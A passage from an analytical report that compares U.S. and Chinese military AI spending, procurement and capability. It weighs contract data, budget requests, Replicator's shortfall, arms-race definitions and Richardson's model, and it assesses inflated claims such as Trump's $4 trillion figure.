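A newer comparison uses contract records and involves no scaling up. McFaul and colleagues found that the PLA and Chinese defence conglomerates awarded $535.5 million in AI-related contracts with published prices over 2023 and 2024, or about $268 million a year. If the notices without a price were worth as much on average, the figure would be about $366 million a year.

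Stanford HAI found $810 million in AI-related U.S. federal contracts and "other transaction agreements" in 2024. These agreements are flexible deals that agencies often use for prototypes. The Defense Department accounted for 74 percent of the total, or about $600 million, roughly twice the Chinese figure.

The Georgetown definition is probably the looser of the two, which should make China's spending look larger by comparison. But the PLA chooses which contracts to publish, while U.S. agencies report theirs to a federal database. Even the Pentagon's $600 million in contracts is only a third of the $1.8 billion it requested for AI that year. The PLA's total could easily be several times its published contracts.

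### Why the 2026 and 2027 requests don't fit

The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $112.5 billion for AI, command networks and autonomous systems. Dividing that by the PLA's $1.6 billion would suggest that the United States outspends China 70 to one.

The $1.6 billion was meant as a minimum, based on contracts signed in 2020 and a defence budget for 2021. The $112.5 billion is what an administration hoped to get for several years of work, and most of it depended on a bill that was very unlikely to pass. The ratio between them is meaningless because it assumes that the PLA has bought nothing more since 2020 and that Congress grants every dollar.

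The figures also cover different kinds of spending. About two-fifths of the American total, $46 billion, is for computing infrastructure. Fedasiuk and colleagues would have counted a PLA unit's large purchase of servers in 2020 only if the contract's title contained one of their 14 keywords.

The 2026 request of $13.4 billion is closer in size to the Chinese estimates, but about 90 percent of it is for vehicles. The remaining $1.4 billion or so also isn't comparable to the PLA's $1.6 billion, because the Chinese figure includes vehicles and is about five years older.

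Estimating both countries' spending with the method used for China would be no better. Acharya and Arnold assumed that AI took 1 to 10 percent of Chinese military research spending. The Pentagon's research request for 2027 totals $210.4 billion, according to GovCIO Media's *FY27 Budget Maps Out Plans for Federal IT Modernization*, so the same shares would give $2 billion to $21 billion. Yet the Pentagon classified $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance alone as research, more than twice the top of that range.

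A fair comparison for 2026 would need a new sample of PLA contracts with prices and a figure for the U.S. funding Congress has enacted, both using the same definition. No such sample exists. The illustrative estimates of $2.3 billion to $5.7 billion for the PLA in 2026 can't replace it because they are based on AI's share of contracts in 2020.

### Company spending

The China Finance 40 Forum's figure of $220 billion for China consists of $160 billion in capital expenditure, mostly for equipment and data centres, and $60 billion for training and running models. On these figures, China spends about a quarter as much as the United States, compared with about one-eighth when only the capital spending of big technology firms is counted. The team argues that the second comparison, though common, gives an incomplete picture of the gap.

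Rhodium Group, an American research firm, expects Chinese AI capital spending to double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), compared with about $800 billion for U.S. data centres. Its September 2026 paper, *Examining China's AI Financing*, puts China at 15 to 20 percent of the American level. The estimate is based on a list of 13 companies, including the state-owned telecom operators. It apparently also includes TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which isn't on the list.

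The two sources agree fairly well on China's capital spending. The Forum's $160 billion is 19 percent of its $840 billion U.S. total, within Rhodium's range. The Forum gets to a quarter only by adding $60 billion for training and running models, and that part of its comparison looks weak. If U.S. data centres alone cost $800 billion, the Forum's U.S. total leaves just $40 billion for everything else, less than it allows for China. Yet UDN's *陸拚AI基建 今年豪砸4.4兆 儘管投資強勁仍僅約美國20%*, citing the Rhodium study, reports that all Chinese model developers together have about a tenth of the yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so American companies almost certainly spend more on running models.

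Some of the $60 billion may also be counted twice, because the rent developers pay Alibaba for servers helps to fund machines already included in Alibaba's capital spending. About a sixth is therefore a better estimate than a quarter, which probably overstates China's spending.

Wallstreetcn's *AI大战--中美风格不同* cites Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2026 of more than $750 billion in capital spending by five American companies and about $100 billion by four Chinese ones. These figures support the one-eighth ratio of Chinese to American spending.

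Goldman warns against concluding that China has only a small fraction of America's computing power. By mid-2025 China's data centre capacity had reached 60 percent of the American level, partly because building in China is much cheaper. The state also pays for a large share, and plans to invest 2 trillion yuan in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, about $60 billion a year. Adding this to the four companies' $100 billion gives the Forum's $160 billion, but the match may be a coincidence, because the state plan probably includes some of the telecom operators' spending.

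Capacity is an imperfect measure too. It includes data centres that do no AI work and the many Chinese centres that are underused, and it doesn't account for chip quality.

The gap is wider in venture capital and other private funding. American AI companies raised $285.9 billion in 2025 and Chinese ones $12.4 billion, according to Stanford HAI, a ratio of 23 to one. One $40 billion round for OpenAI was more than three times the Chinese total. Over the whole period since 2013 the ratio is less than six to one, so the 2025 figure partly reflects an unusually large year for American fundraising.

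Stanford HAI rightly cautions that private investment understates China's spending, because state funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. But that 24-year total is smaller than one year of American private investment in AI. If state funds added $20 billion to the Chinese total for 2025, the ratio of U.S. to Chinese investment would still be about nine to one. That $20 billion is roughly what the funds would have averaged per year if they had invested the entire $184 billion after 2014.

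Announced totals are easily included in lists of investments. The Stanford report's timeline for 2025 has two that do not represent spending in that year. One is a "$138 billion state VC fund" in China, which is evidently the one trillion yuan that planners hoped to attract from other investors. The other is $500 billion for Stargate, an American data centre venture whose backers planned to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029.

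Chinese private funding has also changed quickly. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, according to UDN. The 2026 figure includes stock market listings and share sales, which Stanford's private investment figures leave out, so the two years aren't directly comparable. But the 23-to-one ratio is probably out of date.

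### Is all AI military AI?

The military rows of the table hardly matter if civilian AI can readily become military AI, as The Next Web's *Why China's 'military AI budget' is irrelevant* (2019) argues in reply to Acharya and Arnold's study. The article compares AI to electricity and atomic physics. Once a laboratory has discovered a method, any army can use it, whether the money came from an education or a defence budget. The article claims that the technology Alibaba's fashion software uses to judge outfits could power missile targeting just as easily.

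The argument is somewhat persuasive for general-purpose software such as translation tools, since an army and a travel company could use much the same ones. PLA contractors installed DeepSeek's models within months of their release, without paying for the models themselves. In 2020 the Strategic Support Force ordered a multilingual text-processing system from Nanjing Glaucus-Tech. The company also advertises speech recognition that translates into Chinese with 80 percent accuracy, and its products run on commercial Nvidia processors.

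Commercial AI is much harder to convert for missile targeting. Fashion software learns from photographs of clothes, which are plentiful, but software for a missile that finds ships by radar has to learn from examples of how foreign ships look on radar, which shopping sites don't collect. Fedasiuk and colleagues report that the PLA has struggled to get such data, partly because it has little operational experience. Gathering the data, retraining the model, fitting it onto a small processor and testing it in a weapon all take money and time. For example, the Pentagon requested $6.8 billion for 2027 to build AI into its existing platforms and systems.

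The comparison with electricity also weakens the article's conclusion. An air base can't operate without power, but nobody counts spending on power stations as defence spending.

If all AI counts as military, that must apply to both countries. The Next Web concludes that China's probable lead in overall AI research is what matters, but that lead was in government spending. Its own example is a product of Alibaba, a private company, and when company spending is included, the United States leads by about four to one on the Forum's figures and nearly six to one on Rhodium's.

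Even if military-civil fusion gives the PLA better access to Chinese companies than the Pentagon has to American ones, China would need to turn its civilian AI spending to military use at four to six times the American rate to match the United States. Nobody has measured that rate in either country, but an advantage that large seems unlikely. In 2019 only about 2 percent of China's private high-tech firms did any defence work, and the Pentagon has since signed contracts with several of the leading American AI developers.

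## Does more spending produce more military capability?

A military that has paid for AI still has several jobs to do before it has something it can use in a war. Suppose the small coastal force from the earlier example wants drones that find foreign warships and pass their positions to a missile battery. It needs:

1. **Chips and computing**, to train the recognition model and then to run it on the drone.
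2. **Data**, meaning thousands of pictures of the right ships from the right angles, including in fog and at night.
3. **Integration**, so that the drone's report reaches a commander and then the battery in a form both can use.
4. **Testing**, to learn how often the model mistakes a ferry for a frigate and what it does when an enemy jams its signal.
5. **Training**, so that crews and commanders know when to trust it.
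6. **Production**, in a factory that can make hundreds of drones and replace the ones the force loses.

Extra spending helps most when it addresses what is holding a project back. If a military has no pictures of foreign warships, for example, spending more on chips only lets it train a poor ship-recognition model faster. Based on public evidence, China's main difficulties are with chips, data and command, while the United States has had more trouble with integration and production.

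### What the PLA asked for

The best public evidence of what the PLA wants is its requests for proposals, which it issues before awarding contracts. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They identified the requests using the method from the earlier Georgetown study of suppliers, then read a large subset themselves. They focused on command, sensing, targeting, communications and cyber operations, and left most robots and autonomous vehicles for later reports.

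Many requests were for decision-support software, which gathers information and helps a commander choose what to do. Some units wanted to predict social unrest or political tension from news and social media. Closer to the battlefield, one request was for software that matches intelligence from several sources to a target's location. Another was for a system to control more than 80 drones or other aircraft at once, over more than 200 miles.

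The researchers noticed that requests for sensing technology concentrated on the sea. Units asked for models of ocean noise, salinity and water temperature, which a navy needs to distinguish a submarine from its surroundings. Others wanted to combine images from drones, thermal cameras and satellites, including foreign-owned ones.

U.S. doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a time, striking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests dealt with the first three. Some were for software to help missiles tell targets from background clutter or help torpedoes home in. The requests about space are harder to interpret. The Chinese word for "target" (目标) can also mean an object to be observed, and "algorithm" may have meant ordinary orbital mechanics.

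The study's material on drone swarms is mostly about communications, such as networks that let different kinds of unmanned vehicles exchange data. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) wrote in *China's AI Arsenal*, a *Foreign Affairs* article published a month later, that the PLA was developing swarms of aerial drones that can identify and track an enemy and coordinate attacks.

Most of the requests had small budgets, suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is trying out many cheap ideas quickly and expects some to fail. That is plausible for the research projects, but a short deadline can also mean that a unit is buying finished products. One request for base security listed more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses, all of which a supplier could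 deliver without experimenting. Many requests also excluded companies less than three years old, as the gyroscope tender did, which is odd for a buyer looking for new ideas.

The researchers say they don't know how much of what the PLA requested worked or entered service. The Georgetown team's earlier study found 2,857 contract awards for the same two years, about a third of the number of requests, but that ratio is not a success rate because a single purchase can produce both a notice of intent and a tender, and the PLA does not publish every award. The requests have also disappeared from the public web, and the later study does not cite them individually, so outsiders can't easily check how the team classified them.

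### Chips, data and command in China

U.S. export controls have made it harder for the PLA to get advanced chips but have not cut off its supply. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and identified a network of 374 companies connected to the trade in Nvidia's AI chips. The A100, which the U.S. barred from sale to China in October 2022, appears in 177 records, and the newer H100 appears in 58. WireScreen also reports failed tenders and shortages among suppliers.

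Some known PLA requests for computing power are small. The Emerging Technology Observatory describes a May 2025 request from a PLA laboratory for sixteen H100 chips for research with Chinese language models. Another unit requested 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, equivalent to about 1,100 processor cores running for a year. These amounts suit research and running existing models, but training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips.

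Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company profits from sales to China, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. The requests show that some units want the chips anyway, but not how many the PLA uses. The controls probably affect the PLA more through the civilian companies whose models it uses. If DeepSeek or Alibaba trains a weaker model for lack of chips, the PLA gets a weaker model too.

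China can't easily buy combat experience. It last fought a full-scale war in 1979, against Vietnam. Partly for that reason, the PLA is short of training data such as classified images of foreign equipment and the electromagnetic signatures of enemy radars, according to *China's AI Arsenal*. The requests for ocean data look like an attempt to fill part of the gap. Exercises can supply some of the rest, but the PLA has to play the enemy in them.

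The PLA's centralised command may also limit what it gains from AI. In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Bresnick doubts that the PLA can make full use of decision-support software under such a system, or that it has enough technically skilled people to build the software. A battalion commander who gets an answer in ten seconds saves little time if he must then wait an hour for permission to act.

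Chinese leaders want these tools partly because they don't trust their officers' judgement. But an officer who struggles to judge a situation unaided is also less likely to notice when the software is wrong. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* reports that PLA researchers see AI-enabled battlefield command as a distant prospect.

Purges have also removed some of the people who would manage this work. Li Shangfu ran the PLA's equipment department before he became defence minister in 2023, and the Party expelled him the next year for taking bribes. In October 2025 it expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, along with other senior officers. The purges could hinder AI procurement if officers who fear an investigation delay decisions or stay with familiar state suppliers. If bribes had been steering contracts to worse products, though, removing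 the people who took them should eventually help.

### Replicator's record

Replicator was the Pentagon's best-known attempt to buy cheap autonomous systems quickly. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced it in August 2023 with the goal of fielding "multiple thousands" of systems within 18 to 24 months. Two years later the Pentagon had delivered hundreds, according to current and former officials cited by DefenseScoop (2025). The Congressional Research Service also found "hundreds" rather than "thousands", Responsible Statecraft reported. The Pentagon keeps the exact number secret, but any total in the hundreds is less than half the goal.

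Officials nevertheless described the programme as a success. T.S. Allen, who had directed it at the Defense Innovation Unit, said that thousands more drones were on contract when he left, calling the result "sort of, mission accomplished", according to Aviation Today (2025). But the target counted only drones in service, and those on contract had not yet been delivered.

Supporters also told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator's more important purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys new technology. If it succeeded, later programmes should deliver faster. The early evidence is mixed. In December 2025 the Pentagon began an effort to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or less than $3,000 each, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. In the first round, Neros Technologies delivered its full order of 2,400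 in early July 2026, but only two other companies filled theirs, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. The rest had orders but could not get enough parts, so money was not their main obstacle.

The Defense One opinion article *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) blames Replicator's shortfall on several problems. Some drones had technical faults, others were unfinished when the Pentagon chose them, and many were too expensive and slow to make in large numbers. They also didn't work well with existing command systems, and the Pentagon failed to buy software that could direct a large swarm of different drones. Replicator had no budget line of its own, so officials had to keep moving money from elsewhere.

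The wider purchasing system is also slow. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul call its pace "glacial", although they note that Congress included measures to speed it up in its 2026 defence authorisation law. They also criticise the administration for declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk early in 2026, which effectively barred one of the leading American developers from government work. A larger budget does not help the Pentagon use Anthropic's models under that restriction.

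### Could the Pentagon spend $54.6 billion well?

The 2027 request would give the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which took over Replicator, about 240 times its 2026 budget. Defense One doubts that the group has the contracting officers, lawyers and programme managers to commit that much in a year. Most of the money would remain available for up to five years, but spending it evenly over that period would still mean about $10.7 billion a year, or 47 times the 2026 budget.

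Congress seems unlikely to test this. The House Appropriations Committee's summary of the defence bill lists $1 billion for the group, more than four times its 2026 budget but less than 2 percent of the request. The group's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, said in September 2026 that his greatest concern was losing momentum if it got no funding, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026).

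Marks also said that a special forces unit in Alabama was exercising with six to eight unmanned systems, each requiring different skills, and that he wanted the military to choose one or two. A group under pressure to spend quickly could easily buy more types instead, which would add to the training burden.

The organisation in charge keeps changing as well. In 2025 Replicator moved from the Defense Innovation Unit to the DAWG, under U.S. Special Operations Command, according to The Washington Times. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced that a new Task Force Autonomous Warfare would absorb the DAWG, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be the fourth organisation to run this work in about four years. It is due to start by 1 October 2027, with purchasing powers like those of a military service,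 according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026).

Hegseth argues that expanding quickly requires a central structure. A single buyer might reduce the number of incompatible drones, and a permanent command would have the budget line that Replicator lacked. Mark Cancian, a senior adviser at CSIS, prefers the Missile Defense Agency model, in which the agency develops systems and hands them to the services. He thinks it would be a "very bad idea" for a distant command to run the services' drone operations, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*. The new command also needs authority from Congress, where support looked tenuous in December 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

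Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but it does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing the area, the type of target and the time of an attack. Defense One also argues that people cannot oversee thousands of drones at once, but this objection goes too far because the policy allows that broader kind of control. Commanders can make these choices responsibly only if testing has shown how the swarm behaves, and that testing is another cost that comes after the purchase.

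### Who is ahead?

Claims that one country leads often mix evidence from systems that have been displayed, bought, fielded or used in combat. A displayed system may be a mock-up, and one that a military has bought may be a prototype. Troops may not yet use a fielded system well. Only combat shows how a system performs against an enemy trying to defeat it.

The best-known judgement in China's favour is that the American programme for unmanned combat drones is behind China's. Pentagon officials reached this conclusion after a parade in Beijing in September 2025, where the PLA showed drones meant to fly autonomously alongside fighter jets. *US, China race to build AI weapons*, an April 2026 New York Times report by Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, attributes this account to three U.S. defence and intelligence officials. They may have seen secret intelligence that supports the conclusion, but the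 public evidence is the parade itself, and defence officials who want money for drones have a reason to emphasise a gap. The conclusion also concerns only one class of aircraft, so it is weak evidence about AI in general. Frenkel and colleagues write that it is unclear which country is furthest ahead, because many programmes are still in development and budgets are secret.

The evidence on purchases is better, but the two governments publish different amounts of it. There is hardly any basis for comparing fielded systems. The United States had hundreds of Replicator drones in service by August 2025, and China has published no comparable number. NBR considers it impossible to measure accurately how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces.

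The American lead is clearest in combat use. In February 2024 U.S. forces used Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. That experience gives the United States data and trained users, and the PLA has had no comparable opportunity. But strikes on militias are a poor test of how the system would perform against China.

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul think the United States still leads in computing power, technical talent and operational experience, but that China's rapid prototyping could keep the gap narrow. Both claims seem reasonable, though the second depends on the PLA turning its experiments into equipment that units use. Bresnick (2024) wrote in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that it was difficult to know where each military stood. Researchers have since studied thousands of procurement documents, which have taught them much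 more about what the PLA wants but added little to their knowledge of its capabilities.

### What spending can predict

Spending is a reasonable guide to what a military can attempt, since the Pentagon can't build large computing centres or buy 340,000 drones without the money. It is a much poorer guide to when a system will arrive or how well it will work. Replicator had political backing and a deadline and still fell well short of its target, while a PLA trial could produce a useful tool for less than the price of one armoured vehicle.

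Price is also an unreliable guide to effect in battle. In February 2024 Ukraine sank the Russian missile corvette *Ivanovets* off Crimea with explosive sea drones that each cost a small fraction of the ship's price. Operators steered the drones remotely, so the success was not due to AI. Ukraine could afford to send several drones at one ship and lose some on the way.

Marks fears that American ships face the same problem. In a hypothetical example, he compared a $100,000 drone with a $2 billion ship. At those prices, an attacker could lose 1,000 drones for every hit and still spend $100 million, a twentieth of what the ship cost.

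Distance can affect how much capability spending produces, however. Ukraine's sea drones traveled a few hundred miles at most. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would have to get its drones across the Pacific and keep them supplied there. About a quarter of the $53.6 billion request for Drone Dominance is for logistics of this kind.

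## Is the spending evidence of an AI arms race?

The published figures only partly support calling this an arms race. Both countries are spending more on military AI, and American officials often cite China when they ask for money. But in an arms race, rivals increase their forces in response to each other, and there is much less evidence that each country's AI spending responds to the other's.

### What makes a build-up a race?

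In a 1958 essay, the political scientist Samuel Huntington described an arms race as a peacetime contest in which two states or alliances keep adding weapons because their aims conflict or they fear each other. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that military AI does not fit the term. The paper relies on Michael Wallace's stricter 1979 definition, which requires the military spending of comparable rivals to grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than domestic politics. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 to 25 percent.

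Together, the definitions require rapid growth, mutual response and a military purpose. Scharre accepts that the United States and China are arguably comparable rivals with closely connected defence policies, but he thinks the term "arms race" does not apply because the spending is too small.

### How fast is the money growing?

SIPRI estimates that Chinese military spending rose 7.4 percent after inflation in 2025, while American spending fell 7.5 percent. Chinese growth was above Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for an arms race.

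The 2027 request could change the American result. A $1.5 trillion budget would be an increase of about 25 percent a year, before inflation, from SIPRI's $954 billion for 2025. If Congress passed only the $1.15 trillion in the yearly appropriations bills, growth would be about 10 percent a year before inflation and less after it. These rates are rough because SIPRI and the Pentagon don't count quite the same things. Even so, the United States would clearly pass Wallace's test only if Congress also approved most of the mandatory spending.

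AI spending has grown faster than total military spending in both countries. The Pentagon's request for AI in the narrow sense doubled between 2020 and 2024, which is about 19 percent a year. The value of the PLA's published AI contracts rose by 12.5 percent between 2023 and 2024. Both rates exceed Wallace's 10 percent threshold, but that threshold was for whole military budgets. Spending on most new technologies would exceed it because it starts from a small base.

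Scharre's main argument is about AI's share of the budget. He cites a Bloomberg Government estimate of $5 billion for the Pentagon's AI-related research in 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. The PLA's estimated $1.6 billion was a similar share of China's official budget, about 0.8 percent. Later American requests look different:

| Money counted | Amount | Compared with | Share |
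|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related research, 2020 | $5 billion | Pentagon budget, over $700 billion | 0.7% |
| AI and autonomy, 2026 request | $13.4 billion | SIPRI's U.S. total for 2025, $954 billion | 1.4% |
| AI, command networks and autonomous systems, 2027 request | $112.5 billion | 2027 request, $1.5 trillion | 7.5% |
| The 2027 figure without autonomous systems and sovereign AI | $12.5 billion | 2027 request, $1.5 trillion | 0.8% |

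If Congress granted the whole 2027 request, Scharre's argument would fail, because 7.5 percent of a much larger budget is not a small share. But most of the increase is for drones and computing centres, and Congress had approved none of it by early December 2026. The share in the last row is back near the 2020 level, although the $5 billion for 2020 probably included some autonomous systems too. Scharre limited his claim to spending "at present", and it still holds for money that Congress has enacted.

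AI's small share of military budgets is also weak evidence against an arms race. Huntington distinguished quantitative races, in which rivals pile up more of the same weapons, from qualitative ones, in which they keep replacing old types with better ones. He thought that only quantitative races demand ever larger budgets. Two militaries could keep improving their targeting software in response to each other for years while spending less than 1 percent of their budgets on it. The size of the budget is a better test for drones, which armies buy in large numbers.

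### Is the money military?

Scharre also compares AI to electricity and notes that private companies account for most AI investment. Including this investment would raise the spending totals but make the word "arms" even less accurate. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* similarly argues that profit drives innovation and that the leading companies are not building weapons. It also warns that AI statistics are so numerous that a careful selection can support any story.

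The Pentagon's drones and the PLA's published AI contracts clearly meet this test. Most of the projected AI spending, $840 billion in the United States and $220 billion in China, does not, although both militaries use some of the resulting models.

Civilian spending can still affect military power in the long run. Scharre thinks countries may well be in a technology race, and he uses the industrial revolution to show what could follow. By 1900, Europe produced 62 percent of the world's manufactured goods, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. Most of the factories behind that power had made civilian goods. Governments therefore have good reason to care who leads in AI, but civilian investment is not an arms build-up.

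### Richardson's model

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote the standard mathematical model of mutual response. Let x be one country's military spending and y its rival's:

dx/dt = a·y − m·x + g

dy/dt = b·x − n·y + h

The left side of each equation is how fast spending is changing. In the first equation, a is how strongly the country reacts to its rival's spending, and m is how strongly the cost of its own forces limits its spending. The constant g is the pressure to spend that is unrelated to the rival's budget, such as ambition or an old grievance. The second equation uses b, n and h in the same way for the rival.

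Suppose a = b = 0.4, m = n = 0.5 and g = h = 10. If both countries spend 100, the rival's forces raise each country's spending by 40, the country's own costs lower it by 50, and the constant adds 10. These changes cancel out, so both countries stay at 100.

Now suppose the first country overestimates its rival by 25 percent. It thinks the rival spends 125, so the upward push becomes 50 and its spending starts to rise by 10 a year. The rival reacts to that real increase, the first country overestimates the reaction as well, and the two settle at 200 and 180. The outcome for other errors, with everything else unchanged, is:

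| First country's error about its rival | First country settles at | Rival settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimates by 25% | 62 | 69 |
| No error | 100 | 100 |
| Overestimates by 25% | 200 | 180 |
| Overestimates by 50% | 1,100 | 900 |
| Overestimates by 100% | no stable level | no stable level |

Spending settles only if m·n, the product of the two countries' restraint, is greater than a·b, the product of their reactions. Without error, m·n is 0.25 and a·b is 0.16. An overestimate of 100 percent doubles the first country's reaction to 0.8, which raises a·b to 0.32, more than m·n. With these numbers, spending has no stable level if the overestimate is above about 56 percent.

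An observer cannot tell from the growth rate which case applies. With an error of 100 percent, spending never settles, but its long-run growth is only about 7 percent a year, which is below Wallace's threshold. With an error of 25 percent, spending settles, but takes about twelve years to cover half the distance from 100 to 200. An observer in the third year could easily mistake the second build-up for the first.

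The model assumes that governments react at a fixed rate and cannot decide to stop, and it sets no limit on what a country can afford. It includes only two countries, although China also plans against Taiwan and Japan, and the United States against Russia. It measures spending but not what the money buys. It also leaves out the possibility of war, so underestimating a rival appears to be a harmless way for both sides to save money.

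Nobody has measured a or b for Chinese and American AI spending, because that would take many years of comparable figures for both countries, which do not exist. The model is mainly useful for showing that a government's mistakes about its rival can raise both sides' spending.

### The Beijing parade

The clearest public case of one country reacting to the other is the U.S. response to the September 2025 parade in Beijing, which persuaded Pentagon officials that the American combat drone programme was behind. Frenkel and colleagues report that U.S. officials then pushed American defence companies to move faster. In March 2026 Anduril, a defence start-up, began making drones like those in the parade at a factory outside Columbus, Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. A defence official described the early start as part of an effort to close the gap with China.

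This fits the idea of a race, but the parade probably explains only a small part of the spending. The Air Force chose Anduril to develop such a drone in April 2024, and the company announced the Ohio factory in January 2025, eight months before the parade. The parade may therefore explain why production started three months early, but it cannot explain the programme itself. The Pentagon had also requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy before the parade. Its much larger 2027 request came afterwards, but that alone doesn't show that the parade caused it.

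There is a stronger case that the United States is responding to China's years-long build-up. When Hicks announced Replicator in 2023, she presented it as an answer to China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. A general response like this is harder to date than a reaction to a parade, but it probably accounts for more of the spending.

The evidence that China responds to the United States is weaker. China's official defence budget has grown by about 7 percent a year since 2023. American spending was less steady, so Chinese planners do not seem to be adjusting the total each year to match it. However, they may have set a steady rate because they already considered American power a threat, and spending can shift towards AI without changing the total.

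The PLA has copied American institutions such as the Defense Innovation Unit, which is a kind of response, though an inexpensive one. A better test would be whether the PLA bought more AI after the Replicator announcement in August 2023. The Georgetown contract data show growth of 20 percent between late 2023 and late 2024, but they begin only about eight months before the announcement, which is too short a baseline to show whether growth sped up.

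### Four trillion dollars

In early December 2026 Trump wrote on social media that China was spending "over 4 Trillion Dollars, including Subsidies" on its military. CBS News reports that in the same post he urged Congress to approve $1.5 trillion for American defence.

Crosscheck's *Trump Overstates China’s Military Spending by Over 10x in Defense Push* (2026) puts Trump's $4 trillion figure for China's military spending at 7 to 14 times any credible estimate. Eaglen's estimate of $711 billion for 2022 is higher than those behind that range, but Trump's figure is still more than five times hers. SIPRI estimates that China spent $336 billion in 2025, or 1.7 percent of its economy, so $4 trillion would be about a fifth of its economy.

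Trump's $4 trillion figure is too high even "including Subsidies." If every Chinese guidance fund had raised its full target and spent it all on the military in one year, that would add about $1.5 trillion, and the total with SIPRI's estimate would still be less than half of $4 trillion. The funds actually invest over many years, mostly in civilian companies. Four trillion yuan would be about $580 billion, which is within the range of published estimates, but there is no evidence that Trump confused the currencies.

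With an overestimate this large, spending in the Richardson example would have no stable level. But the example assumes that a government acts on its error, and Congress showed little sign of doing so. The claim also can't explain the budget request it was meant to support, because the request was already eight months old. In Richardson's model, governments set budgets based on what they believe about a rival, but here the administration sought the budget first and then gave a figure for the rival's spending. That looks more like the domestic politics that Wallace excluded from his definition.

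Like the old $70 billion forecast of Chinese AI spending, Trump's figure came with no explanation of how it was calculated, so nobody could check the calculation for errors.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. U.S. intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, after the first spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, intelligence agencies put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

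The build-up continued after the correction. The Kennedy administration went ahead with a force that grew to 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because the programme already had support in the Air Force, industry and Congress. The Soviet Union expanded its own force rapidly in the 1960s and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970. Historians disagree about how much the Soviets were reacting to American missiles, but the episode suggests that spending prompted by a mistaken estimate can continue after the estimate is corrected.

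The missile gap is a better parallel for the judgement that the American drone programme is behind China's than for the $4 trillion claim. Intelligence analysts estimated the gap in good faith, from evidence they knew was incomplete, and the drone judgement also comes from officials who may have seen secret intelligence.

Estimates of military AI are harder to correct than estimates of missiles, because a satellite can photograph a missile launcher but can't photograph a targeting program or count how many units use it. Chinese procurement notices gave outsiders some of that information, but Beijing can stop publishing them.

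### Other reasons to spend

Both governments would be increasing their spending on AI even without a military rival. China's guidance funds are mainly industrial policy, since officials want local companies, jobs and chips that do not depend on American suppliers. American plans to finance mineral and technology companies have similar aims. Industrial policy is not a build-up of weapons, though it can be a response to a rival. China's drive for its own chips, for example, became more urgent after U.S. export controls.

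Companies and officials also benefit from talk of a race. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden AI developers, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which sells AI weapons, has compared them to nuclear deterrence and "mutually assured destruction". These interests give people a reason to exaggerate a Chinese threat. That justifies checking their claims but not dismissing them, since the threat could still be real.

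The war in Ukraine may explain much of the drone spending. Frenkel and colleagues list France, Germany, Britain, Poland, India, Israel and Iran among the countries that are rearming or investing in military AI. Most have little reason to match China's forces, which suggests that the war and the technology are leading many countries to make similar investments.

The details of the 2027 request point to both causes. The small drones the Pentagon wants to buy for less than $3,000 each resemble the ones Ukraine uses, and would have difficulty covering the distances of a Pacific war. The request also includes drones that fly with fighter jets and $13.5 billion to supply drone forces far from home, which make more sense for a war with China. It might be possible to divide the money roughly by likely enemy, but the Pentagon hasn't published such a breakdown.

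### Is underestimating China worse?

Some analysts would reply that these doubts matter less than the risk of losing a war. Jacqueline Deal, whose consultancy produced the estimate of Chinese equipment spending at American prices, told CBS News that China "has been building up as if war could come any day". The United States wastes money if it overestimates China, but it could lose a war over Taiwan if it underestimates China, and it would not have time to build the missing ships and drones once fighting began.

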